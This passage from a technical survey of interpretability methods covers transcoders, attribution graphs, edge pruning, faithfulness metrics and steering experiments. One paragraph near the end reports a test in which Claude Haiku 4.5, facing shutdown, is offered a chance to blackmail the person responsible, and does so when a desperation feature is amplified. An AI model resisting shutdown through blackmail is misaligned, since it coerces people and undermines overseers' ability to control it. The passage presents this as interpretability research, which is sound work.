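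The method helped a little when few features were selected. On the indirect-object task with 50 features, output faithfulness rose from 0.27 to 0.30 in Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.29 to 0.34 in Gemma-2-2B. These gains are small next to the standard deviations, which were about 0.16 and 0.40. With 200 features the gain disappeared, and faithfulness was still only 0.43 in Llama and 0.55 in Gemma. Selections that were already large for a person to read therefore missed about half of the behaviour.

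When features were patched one at a time, an average of only 185 in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any measurable effect, because other features compensated for the missing one. Beyond about 200 features, ranking them by their individual effects was no better than ranking them at random.

### Learned edge masks

A different approach is to choose all the edges at once by training. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, apply it to the connections between attention heads and MLP layers, without transcoders. Each edge gets a mask, a number z between 0 and 1 that mixes the sender's normal output with its output on a corrupted prompt:

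what the edge carries = z × normal output + (1 − z) × corrupted output

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the masks, driving most of them to zero while changing the model's predictions as little as possible. Each mask is then rounded to 0 or 1. Because the masks are trained together, an edge can be kept for its effect in combination with other edges.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using 200 examples and removing 96.6% of the edges. The divergence column shows how far the circuit's predictions were from the model's, so lower is better.

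| Method | Divergence | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching of edges | 3.47 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC (patching edges repeatedly) | 0.92 | 5.2 hours |
| Learned masks | 0.25 | 46 minutes |

Only the learned masks did better than a random choice between the two names, which would give a divergence of 0.69. The methods performed more similarly on simpler tasks. Learned masks also matched ACDC's circuits with about 2.65 times fewer edges, and they recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers compiled from known programs.

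The method also scales to larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, 1,041 of about 3.9 million edges were enough to evaluate logical expressions with 79.25% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The pruning took 32 H100 chips. However, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on only 90% of the prompts, so on some prompts only one of the two was right. Training also rewards any set of edges that reproduces the model's output, whether or not the model relies on them.

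*Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to save time by using gradient scores to discard the weakest edges before training masks on the rest. On the indirect-object task, this took 26 minutes instead of 49 and gave nearly the same divergence (0.188 compared with 0.190).

In Gu and colleagues' case study, selecting only the edges with the highest gradient scores dropped some of the four S-Inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. These heads, which keep the Name Movers from attending to the wrong name, are essential to the task, but their edges get low gradient scores. The combined method kept all four because its first threshold was loose enough. The masks cannot restore heads that the first step removes, and Gu and colleagues have not yet worked out how to set the first threshold. They tested only this one task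 and model.

### Selecting edges by sign

Ranking edges by magnitude, which keeps large negative edges, is better for reproducing the model. In the example, the three inputs to L sum to 4. The two largest in magnitude, +6 and −3, sum to 3, which is closer to that total than the 7 from the two most positive, +6 and +1. Selecting the most positive edges is better for finding what supports the answer.

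Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, found that ranking by size alone can include too many negative edges even when the goal is to reproduce the model. They changed the selection in three ways, starting from integrated-gradients scores for edges:

- They reserved a set share of the circuit for the most positive edges and filled the rest by size.
- They recomputed the scores on ten resamples of the data and dropped edges whose sign was uncertain.
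- They replaced the usual greedy search with an exact optimisation, which finds the highest-scoring set of edges in which every node has an input and an output.

Resampling showed that some edge scores change sign between samples, which a single graph cannot show. This happened to 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and 6.5% in a small Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions.

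Combining the reserved share with exact optimisation brought circuits closer to the model in four of six test settings, mostly by a few per cent, and made them worse in the other two. The best share of positive edges differed between models and tasks. Exact optimisation was much better than greedy search at maximising the total score, but this barely improved the circuits. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that weaknesses in the scores limit how much a better selection rule can help.

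### A fixed share for each layer

A single threshold for the whole graph can remove an entire layer if its scores are smaller than those elsewhere. Suppose the edges between one pair of layers score 100, 50 and 10, and those between another pair score 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A threshold of 5 keeps every edge in the first pair and none in the second, which cuts any path that needs edges from both.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this by pruning each pair of layers separately. They sort the edges in each pair by absolute score and keep the fewest needed to reach a chosen share of that pair's total. At 90%, the example would keep the top two edges in each pair. They then discard every node that no longer has a path to the final prediction. They developed the method to study failures on realistic tasks, including prompts of more than 12,000 tokens, where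 the nodes are whole residual-stream vectors rather than features.

*DifFRACT* similarly divides its graphs, with separate 80% thresholds for text and image features. Text features matter mostly in early layers and image features in later ones, so a single threshold could remove whole regions of one stream.

When pruning keeps a fixed share of path strength at each step, the losses multiply along the path. Keeping 90% at each of ten successive steps leaves only about 35% at the end. Pruning by graph influence avoids this because graph influence is measured over whole paths to the output, but it can leave a layer with very few nodes.

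## Testing a trace by running only the parts it keeps

A pruned trace leaves out most of the network, so researchers need to check whether the parts it keeps are enough to produce the behaviour. The most common test is to ablate everything else, run what is left and compare its output with the whole model's. Lu and colleagues tested their BERT patterns this way, and Hanna and colleagues used the same kind of test to compare circuits built from averaged gradients. The test measures output faithfulness, but the result depends on how the rest of the model is ablated, and a trace can pass without showing how the model works.

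### The keep-only test

The test needs one output measure, such as the logit difference between two answers, taken under three conditions: on the whole model, on the model with everything ablated, and on the model with everything ablated except the trace. Then

faithfulness = (trace − fully ablated) / (whole model − fully ablated)

A score of 1 means that the trace reproduces the whole model's behaviour, and 0 means that it does no better than the fully ablated model. If the logit difference is 4 in the whole model, −1 with everything ablated and 3 with only the trace intact, the score is (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

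Scores can fall outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in the small model Pythia-70m that scored 3.48, and one in a Gemma model that scored only 0.07. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit favours its answer far more strongly than the model does, so it isn't better than a score of 1. Presumably the ablation removed parts that were suppressing the answer.

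### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues added two companion tests for their 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small. The first is completeness. If the circuit contains everything that matters, then removing some set of heads K from the circuit should have the same effect as removing K from the whole model:

incompleteness = |output of the circuit without K − output of the model without K|

This should be small for every K inside the circuit. When K is the whole circuit, removing it from the model should destroy the behaviour.

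The completeness test detects when a circuit includes only one of the two inputs to an OR gate, which the keep-only test misses. Removing that input breaks the circuit but not the full model, because the model still has the other input.

The second test, minimality, checks that every kept part contributes. For each head, there must be some set K of other kept heads such that removing the head makes a clear difference once K has been removed. The definition needs K because backup heads stay dormant until other heads are removed.

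The 26 heads form about 67 million sets, too many to try them all, so both tests depend on a search for revealing choices of K. Wang and colleagues concluded that their three criteria supported the circuit but also showed gaps in their understanding of it.

### Statistical tests for circuits

A faithfulness of 0.8 is hard to judge without something to compare it with. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the criteria into statistical tests that don't require a search. Three of the tests describe an ideal circuit:

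- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the model should be about equally likely to do better at the task. The researchers allowed each a chance of between 40% and 60%.
- **Independence:** with the circuit removed, the model's score on an input should be statistically unrelated to the intact model's score on it.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one. To get useless edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those. An edge counts as unnecessary if its effect doesn't clearly stand out from these.

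The tests covered four circuits that researchers had found by hand and two tiny transformers whose correct circuits are known because they were compiled from programs.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (small model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation (small model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
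| Choosing a later year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Both circuits from a real language model failed every test. About half the edges in the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit could also be removed with little effect on faithfulness.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit and the model each score higher, but ignores by how much. A circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every input therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half the inputs and far too low on the rest passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data are too weak to show a difference. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass for this reason.

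Two further tests compare a circuit with random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit matches the model better than at least 90% of random circuits of a chosen size. The two GPT-2 circuits passed against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, and the other two passed against random circuits with 30% of the edges. These results rule out luck, but they are less impressive than they sound because a random 90% of the edges will often lack something the task needs.

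The last test, partial necessity, checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing random edges. All four circuits passed when the random edges came from outside the circuit, but the Python circuit failed when they came from anywhere in the model. Oddly, removing either of the two GPT-2 circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when the replacement values came from another prompt but not when they were zero. Shi and colleagues conclude that the damage from removing a circuit isn't enough to judge the circuit by.

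### How much the score depends on procedure

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that no two of the seven earlier studies they examined used the same ablation method. The studies differed in what they ablated (whole nodes, edges or paths), what they put in its place, and whether they treated each position in the text separately. Some ablated everything outside the circuit in a clean run, while others restored the circuit's clean values in a corrupted run. Restoring is the easier test to pass because the clean signal can leave the circuit and travel through the rest of the model.

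Miller and colleagues changed these choices one at a time for the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had reported that the circuit recovers 87% of the model's logit difference, a figure they calculated without subtracting the value for the fully ablated model.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Use values from another prompt instead of averages | Lower, though not significantly so for edges |
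| Use more prompts to compute the averages | Steadily higher |
| Test only sentences that name the recipient second | Higher than when the recipient comes first |
| Average the percentages for each prompt | Much higher |

The first row matters most. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of edges, but they tested it by ablating heads. This leaves every connection between the kept heads in place, including those outside the circuit. Testing only the edges they describe gives a score well over 100%, so the circuit fits the model less well than the 87% suggested.

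The last row depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Prompts on which the model barely prefers either name have a tiny denominator, and on a few of them the circuit's score was tens of thousands of per cent. Averaging first avoids this problem but hides the variation between prompts. The circuit scores 87% overall, but its logit difference on individual prompts is often far too large or far too small.

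Prompt format also affects circuits that an algorithm has found. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find separate circuits for the two name orders in GPT-2 and tested each on both:

| Circuit found on | Recipient named first | Recipient named second |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient named first | −0.12 | 0.20 |
| Recipient named second | −0.25 | 0.12 |

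Both circuits score higher on sentences where the recipient comes second. On those sentences, the circuit found using the other format even scores higher than the circuit found using this one. So a low score can reflect the test sentences as much as the circuit.

The other two circuits that Miller and colleagues tested were just as sensitive to how they were tested. For the Python circuit, ablating edges with averages gave much better results than using values from another prompt. When they kept the circuit only at the positions its discoverers had specified, its score dropped sharply, so other positions must also contribute. The third circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Ablating the whole model with averages reduced accuracy to chance, about 33%. With values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, accuracy was 0%, because the replacements pushed the model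 towards the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% with these values. This doesn't refute its discoverers, who had only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. In one of the compiled transformers, an edge carries only each token's position, which is the same for every prompt. The edge isn't needed when its value is replaced with the value from another prompt, since nothing changes, but it is essential when its value is set to zero, which destroys the position information. The study that introduced ACDC used the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer while its algorithms searched with values from other prompts, and the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the correct answer, and scored edges instead of nodes, all three algorithms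 recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the indirect-object task, replacing the activations of removed parts with their averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name comes next, so this tests only how the model selects the name. Zero ablation, which sets those activations to zero, also tests how the model predicts that a name is needed. Both are reasonable to study, but a faithfulness score means little unless the researcher says which one it measures.

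### A benchmark for circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (2025) fixes these choices so that methods can be compared on equal terms. It covers 12 combinations of model and task, using four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks on indirect objects, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions. Each method ranks a model's components or edges, and the benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and so on up to 100%. It sets everything else to the value it has on a contrasting prompt.

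The benchmark then plots faithfulness against the share of parts kept. Its main score, CPR, is the area under this curve. A second score is the area between the curve and 1, so faithfulness above 1 counts as an error and the best score is 0.

Arora and colleagues, whose Matryoshka attribution leads the public ranking, point out that the logit difference used in CPR has no upper limit, so overshooting at one size can make up for a poor match at another. A circuit that matched the model exactly at every size would score just under 1. Their score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected edges favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does, not that they match it more closely.

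On ten tasks, their method averaged a CPR of 1.67 when they trained it to enlarge the logit difference and 0.96 when they trained it to stay close to the model. Because a higher CPR is usually read as better, the version that imitates the model more closely ranks lower.

The other flaw is that large circuits dominate the area. Circuits that keep at least half of the components contribute half of it, while circuits of up to 1%, the only ones a person could hope to read, contribute less than a hundredth. Even a random ranking scores about 0.25. Arora and colleagues therefore propose a measure called compactness, which is how often the circuit ranks the original answer above the contrasting one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale so that going from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as going from 10% to 100%. Their method had the highest CPR for every type of component they tried, but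 integrated gradients sometimes matched or beat it on compactness.

The researchers also repeated the comparison with zero ablation. Gradient methods that had done well when replacement values came from a contrasting prompt did much worse. AttnLRP, which modifies the gradient in a similar way to RelP, held up much better than a version of integrated gradients that samples random points along the line. Matryoshka attribution still did well, but the researchers had retrained it for this test using zero ablation. A ranking that works under one kind of ablation may therefore not work under another.

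### Right answers by the wrong means

The most serious objection to keep-only tests remains even after the procedure is fixed. A large network contains many parts that push the output in opposite directions. Forty such parts can be removed in about a trillion combinations, and a search scored only on the final output can find one in which the removed effects cancel. The remaining circuit is then tiny and gives the right answer, even though the removed parts mattered. This happened on a small scale in the earlier three-path network, where two dropped paths cancelled.

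Experiments on weight-sparse transformers suggest this is a real problem. Researchers train these models with most of their weights forced to zero, hoping to make their circuits small and readable. They then extract a circuit by learning which nodes to keep so that the model still does well on a narrow task. A 2026 replication mostly confirmed that weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than ordinary ones, and the circuits looked interpretable. But several checks suggested that the circuits didn't describe what the models were doing.

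One check applied pruning to a nonsense task. In the normal version, the model completes sentences such as "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with more than 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the real task. It is somewhat reassuring that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the original model doesn't have.

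Other checks compared how the pruned circuits and the original models work internally. In one original model, an attention head attends from the last word back to the name. The pruned circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because the only nodes left for the head to copy respond almost exclusively to names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One responded to male names in the original model, but in the circuit it responded to female names with the opposite sign. Another detected questions in the circuit but not in the original model.

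The clearest evidence that a pruned circuit can work differently from the original model comes from new prompts. The task was to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people in a sentence. Every sentence used for pruning had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. The original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 on such sentences and 0.81 when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. The pruning ran 100 times from different starting points, and 77 runs reached a low error. Many of those 77 circuits were wrong on nearly every same-gender sentence, as they would be if they followed the second rule.

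The final normalisation also makes pruning easier. It amplifies whatever remains, as it does in self-repair, so a few nodes can have the same effect as many. Freezing its divisors at their original values made the circuits much larger. Freezing them also improved the circuits' performance on same-gender sentences in the bigger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one, so it isn't a complete solution.

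These models were small, and most of the experiments used zero ablation because it gave the smallest circuits. Mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, but the one for matching a pronoun to a name would have needed about 100 more nodes. The results are stronger evidence against this pruning method than against weight-sparse models themselves.

Participants in the discussion that followed raised the possibility that a search through enough random parts will always find something that works. Earlier research had found that selected parts of an untrained vision network can perform well. One participant compared this to the "lottery ticket" hypothesis, the idea that large networks contain small subnetworks that can learn a task alone, but withdrew the comparison because those subnetworks still need training, while the parts of the vision network only had to be selected.

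Attribution graphs may be less prone to this problem, though the replication didn't test this. Ranking nodes by graph influence doesn't involve searching for a set that gives the right output, so it is less likely to pick a set that relies on cancellation. Learned masks, including those of Bhaskar and colleagues and Matryoshka attribution, are instead optimised directly for the output.

### Pruning against an adversary

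One remedy is to remove different selections of the supposedly unimportant parts, wholly or partly, and check that none of these removals changes the output. In the three-path network, removing both dropped paths leaves the output at 6, but removing only the negative one raises it to 10, which shows that the two paths cancel each other out. The completeness test is similar, but it removes sets of parts from inside the circuit rather than outside it.

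Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, built a pruning method on this principle. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. About 10,000 pieces were in use, and an average of 205 mattered at any one position in the text. Every piece gets an importance g between 0 and 1, and its weights are multiplied by a number m, where

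g ≤ m ≤ 1

A piece with importance g = 1 always stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can be removed, kept or partly kept. An ordinary keep-only test sets m, the fraction of each piece that is kept, equal to g. Bushnaq and colleagues also try random values of m, and adversarial values adjusted step by step, using gradients, to do as much damage as possible.

On the prompt "The princess lost", the model gives the next word "her" a probability of 0.586. They pruned the model for this prediction with and without the adversary:

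| How they pruned | Pieces kept | "her", keep-only | "her", random removals | "her", adversarial removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With adversarial removals | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Without them | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |

The six pieces are easy to interpret. One path carries the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and another identifies "lost" as a verb that a pronoun might follow. The six pieces also predict "her" after "The lady lost", so testing them on a similar prompt wouldn't reveal a problem. But an adversary that changes only the supposedly unimportant pieces can almost eliminate the prediction. Pruning with random removals instead gave a graph of 14 pieces that failed the adversarial test just as badly.

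The difference in size is partly due to the settings. Relative to the weight on getting the answer right, the penalty for keeping pieces was about 11 times as heavy in the run that kept six. But in a second example, closing an angle bracket, the penalty was only twice as heavy, and pruning still kept just 14 pieces without the adversary, compared with 158 with it.

The bracket example also shows how a keep-only test can mislead. Removing one layer's attention output pieces from the original model cut the probability of the closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015, so they are essential. Removing them from the larger graph left the keep-only result at about 1.000. Under adversarial removals, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the original model's 0.015.

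Neither graph matches the model's own probabilities when run alone. The model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%, while the 150 pieces give it 100%. The pruning favored a high probability for the correct word rather than agreement with the model, so neither graph accounts for the probability the model gave to other words.

Bushnaq and colleagues think the same weakness affects much of the research on circuits. They tested only a handful of prompts on one small model, which they divided into pieces using their own method. But the weight-sparse experiments, which used a different method and different models, suggest the same conclusion.

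How strong the adversary should be is unsettled. In the examples above, it took only four steps. In a test of the whole decomposition, the divergence from the model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320, so an adversary given enough steps can still break it. But an adversary that is too strong can change the answer by combining tiny, meaningless effects from thousands of unused pieces. Requiring it to use one set of removals for a whole batch of prompts limits this, because it can't tailor the removals to each prompt. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest, as a practical standard, that an explanation should survive the removals people are likely to make when they study or edit the model.

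## Testing a trace by changing the original model

The main check researchers use on attribution graphs is to change something inside the original model, let the effects carry through the rest of it, and compare the result with the trace's prediction. If a graph has a path from feature A through features B and C to the word "basketball", suppressing A should weaken B and C and make the word less likely. This tests mechanistic faithfulness, which is whether the original model works the way the trace describes. Running the trace on its own doesn't show this.

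Testing a trace requires changing the original model. The graph describes the local replacement model, so an experiment on that model would mostly test the graph against itself. *DifFRACT* therefore ablates features in the original image model.

### Changing a feature that the model doesn't have

Features belong to the transcoder, so the original model has no corresponding unit to switch off. To remove a feature with an activation of 3, researchers instead subtract three times its decoder vector from the MLP's output and run the rest of the model.

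This is harder with a cross-layer transcoder, because each feature writes to several layers. Suppose a feature writes 2 at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3, and the model's own layer 3 produces that 1 only because it reads the 2. If a researcher subtracts both amounts while the model runs, removing the 2 already makes layer 3 write 1 less, and subtracting the 1 counts that effect twice. The total falls by 4 when it should fall by 3.

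Ameisen and colleagues avoid this double counting with constrained patching. They choose a range of layers, calculate the changed MLP outputs in that range in advance, and hold the outputs at those values. MLPs after the range respond normally. In the example, the total falls by the correct amount, 3.

The disadvantage is that nothing inside the range can change in response to the intervention. In the "DAG" prompt, the features for "Analytics" act mainly through features in layers 13 and above that promote the right letters. A range that covers those layers would hold their outputs constant and hide most of the effect. The measured effect of a feature depends on where the range ends, and no single endpoint captures the full effect.

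Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the change by recalculating them layer by layer, then passes the resulting residual stream back to the original model. But the transcoder supplies those responses, so this is a weaker test of whether the original model would respond the same way. Errors also build up as the method repeatedly converts the stream into features and back. Ameisen and colleagues consider constrained patching better for checking edges.

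### Which effects count as evidence

Even with constrained patching, some of the agreement between the trace and the experiment is automatic. The edge from A to B measures how much A's decoder vectors add to B's input through the frozen attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the same patterns during the experiment, so removing A's decoder vectors almost has to change B by the amount on the edge. If the patching range ends at the layer B reads from, agreement is guaranteed.

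The prediction for C is the real test, because B is a unit of the transcoder, which the original model doesn't use. For C to change as predicted, the original MLP at B's layer has to respond to the altered residual stream by writing roughly what B would have written. If the MLP works differently, or if later components compensate through self-repair, the prediction fails. Freezing the attention patterns makes the test easier to pass, because the change can't alter where any head attends.

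In one of their successful tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 has one set of paths for the last digit of the sum and another for its approximate size. The researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. This suppressed the later features for the last digit but left those for the size mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. The graph had correctly separated the two kinds of information, but it was less useful for predicting which wrong digit would appear. The 8 in 98 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same pattern, suppressing the features for 9 should have produced 92, from 6 + 6, but it produced 91.

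These case studies are fairly lenient tests. The researchers usually changed whole groups of features, often had to reverse them because removing them wasn't enough to change the answer, and typically used the range of layers with the largest effect. In the "DAG" graph, reversing the one feature that promotes "A" as the second letter had only a minor effect on the output until they made the change five times as strong. They call this validation "very coarse" because the graph makes a prediction for every feature at every layer.

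### How well influence predicts the effect of removal

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a more systematic test on 20 prompts. They removed each graph feature across three layers, starting with the layer it reads from, and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. These changes had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with graph influence, the unsigned score used for pruning. Spearman correlation compares two rankings, with 1 for identical order and 0 for no relationship.

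The correlation is good evidence that influence is informative, but it doesn't separate indirect effects from direct ones, so some of the agreement would probably have arisen anyway. The test also used absolute values, so it would still count as a success if one feature raised another that the graph showed it lowering. A correlation between rankings also doesn't show whether the predicted effects are the right size.

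In a second comparison, influence also predicted how much removing a feature would change the model's output. It was a better predictor than the weight of the feature's direct edge to the output, so following the longer paths adds information. The direct edge weight was a better predictor than the feature's activation.

The researchers then tested more general changes. They perturbed the local replacement model and the original model at one token position, using random directions, features' encoder vectors or changes to earlier features, and compared how later activations responded. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Their appendix gives a range of 60–80%. Even if the replacement model's response were scaled to fit the original's as closely as possible, a similarity of 0.8 would leave 36% of the squared change unexplained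 (1 − 0.8²). The error they measured was about 40%.

The errors compounded with depth, so a prediction about features a few layers away is much more reliable than one about a path that crosses the whole model. The predicted direction of the response drifted gradually, but its predicted size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. The researchers suspect that the frozen normalisation is responsible, because the original model rescales the residual stream after a change and the local replacement model doesn't. They froze the attention patterns in both models, so the comparison doesn't measure errors caused by changes in attention.

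### Similar tests on other models

The correlation of 0.72 came from Anthropic's 18-layer research model. *DifFRACT* reports a similar test on the image model FLUX.1. The researchers used the 86 graphs in which they had measured pruning losses. For each graph, they removed 30 influential features from the original model, one at a time, and measured how the inputs to the other 29 changed. The mean Spearman correlation was 0.68 for graphs of image features and 0.55 for graphs of text features. Correlations for individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90.

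This test was harder in one respect, because the rest of the model ran normally and its attention patterns could change. But the graphs are not a random sample, and the test covered only influential features. Predictions were best for the strongest connections. Weaker connections with similar predicted influence could have real effects that differed by a factor of ten or more.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, tested a graph that needs no transcoders. They treat attention heads and MLP layers alike as lookups, in which a set of scores determines how much of each value to add to the stream. Holding these weights at their values on the current prompt makes the graph linear. It also lets the researchers measure how one component affects the scores of another, including the matching scores that attribution graphs leave out:

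- For an attention head, the strength of a connection is the standard deviation, across positions, of what the earlier component adds to the head's matching scores. Adding the same amount to every score would not change where the head attends.
- For an MLP layer, it is the length of the vector that the earlier component adds to the neurons' inputs.

To check these strengths, they added up each component's connections to all later attention heads, then removed its output from the inputs of those heads only and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. They did the same for MLP layers. Across 156 such knockouts in Pythia-6.9B, the average within-layer Spearman correlation between summed strength and the drop in prediction quality was 0.86 for attention and 0.90 for MLPs. In five models of the same family, the averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

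These correlations are higher than those for attribution graphs, but a whole component's total effect on the model's predictions is easier to estimate than one feature's effect on another, which the tests above measure. The researchers also picked only about five components per layer, spread across the range of scores, so each correlation within a layer comes from a few components that should be easy to rank.

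Chen and colleagues also found a clear case in which contribution and causal effect differ. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, components in the first layer received high scores, although they have a smaller role in the circuit found by path patching. To find out why, the researchers compared the task's prompts with similar ones in which no name repeats. Between layers 2 and 6, components in the known connections appeared among the important inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often when no name repeated, while components in the first layer appeared about as often in both sets of prompts.

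The researchers conclude that first-layer components act like a constant that the model adds to every prompt. Patching between two prompts misses these components, so the two methods disagree even though neither is wrong. But separating the constant from the task required matching prompts without the task, and the researchers had none for a second task, choosing a later year.

### Predicting which features steer the model

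Researchers can also test a graph by checking whether it helps them choose features that change the model's output when suppressed or strengthened. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both respond to the word "green" and promote words for green. Suppressing one changed the model's answer from "green" to "red" when it was asked for the colour of grass, but suppressing the other had no effect.

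The two features had different effects because they connect to different features. The one that mattered leads to features for naming colours, including one that promotes the word "green". The other leads to features for hex codes, the six-character codes that represent colours in web pages. The researchers therefore asked for the hex value of green while suppressing this second feature, and the answer changed from the code for green to the code for blue.

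To see whether this works more generally, they collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group using different information. The connections it saw were averages over many texts, not taken from a graph for one prompt, and were weighted by how active the two connected features are together. A score of 0 means the feature that changed the answer always came first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

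| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than the list of promoted words, but the improvement was modest. A score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked 2.1 out of four on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. Ten groups are too few for a precise estimate.

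Anthropic also tried the approach on features related to desperation, in a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 learns that it will be shut down and has an opportunity to blackmail the person responsible, which it normally refuses to do. Only one candidate feature had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others led to features about discussing it. Strengthening that feature made the model commit blackmail, and strengthening the others did not.

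In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) find features by editing a fact in the model. For example, they change the weights of Gemma-2-2B so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, build attribution graphs before and after the edit, and look for features that appear or disappear. They then use constrained patching in the unedited model to test whether adding the new features promotes "Rome" and suppressing the lost ones reduces "Paris".

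Single features rarely had much effect, so the top 5% were patched together and compared with an equally large set chosen by influence. The table shows the change in the answer's logit relative to the average logit, over 24 edits. The filtered sets include only features that changed more than expected based on prompts about unedited facts.

| Features chosen by | Raising the new answer | Lowering the old answer |
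|---|---|---|
| Change after the edit | +9.98 | −42.4 |
| Influence | +5.90 | −41.3 |
| Change after the edit, filtered | +8.16 | −24.8 |
| Influence, filtered | +4.94 | −35.3 |

Comparing the two graphs was clearly better than selecting by influence for finding features that promote a new answer. For finding features that suppress the existing answer, selecting by influence worked about as well as comparing graphs without the filter, and better with it. The figures are for each set of features at its most effective strength and range of layers, so they measure what the features can do under favourable conditions.

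The edit also made the graphs less reliable. Friedman and Song used a transcoder trained on the unedited model, and its replacement score fell by about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact. Some of the change may therefore have ended up in error nodes, where the method can't detect it.

*DifFRACT* tested whether features chosen from a graph could correct a colour in generated images. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 tends to draw a red one. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three others, and varied only how they chose those three. One person then judged 240 images per condition without knowing which method had produced each image.

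| How they chose the other three features | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Activation on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Contrast with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Activation together with the red feature | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

The difference in colour between the last two rows wasn't statistically significant, so the graph's main advantage was destroying fewer objects. It's hard to draw conclusions about the model's normal mechanism from this, because the researchers multiplied each activation by −80. The transcoder also replaced the original MLP in layers with a changed feature.

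A separate test of timing is more informative. FLUX.1 builds an image in four steps, and the graphs showed that text features matter mostly in the early ones. Suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of images when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

### Memorising what the model computes

All the graphs above that use transcoders assume that the transcoder computes activations the same way the original model does. Accurate reconstruction can't confirm this, because a transcoder can produce the right activations by a different method. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how this happens in a network small enough that the correct mechanism is known.

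The network takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It does this exactly, with two neurons for each number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs, most of them containing many zeros, learned the same solution. Olah then repeated one input, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), throughout the training data. When p made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an extra feature that recognises p and writes the whole answer at once:

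contribution to the output = p × ReLU(λ p·x − b)

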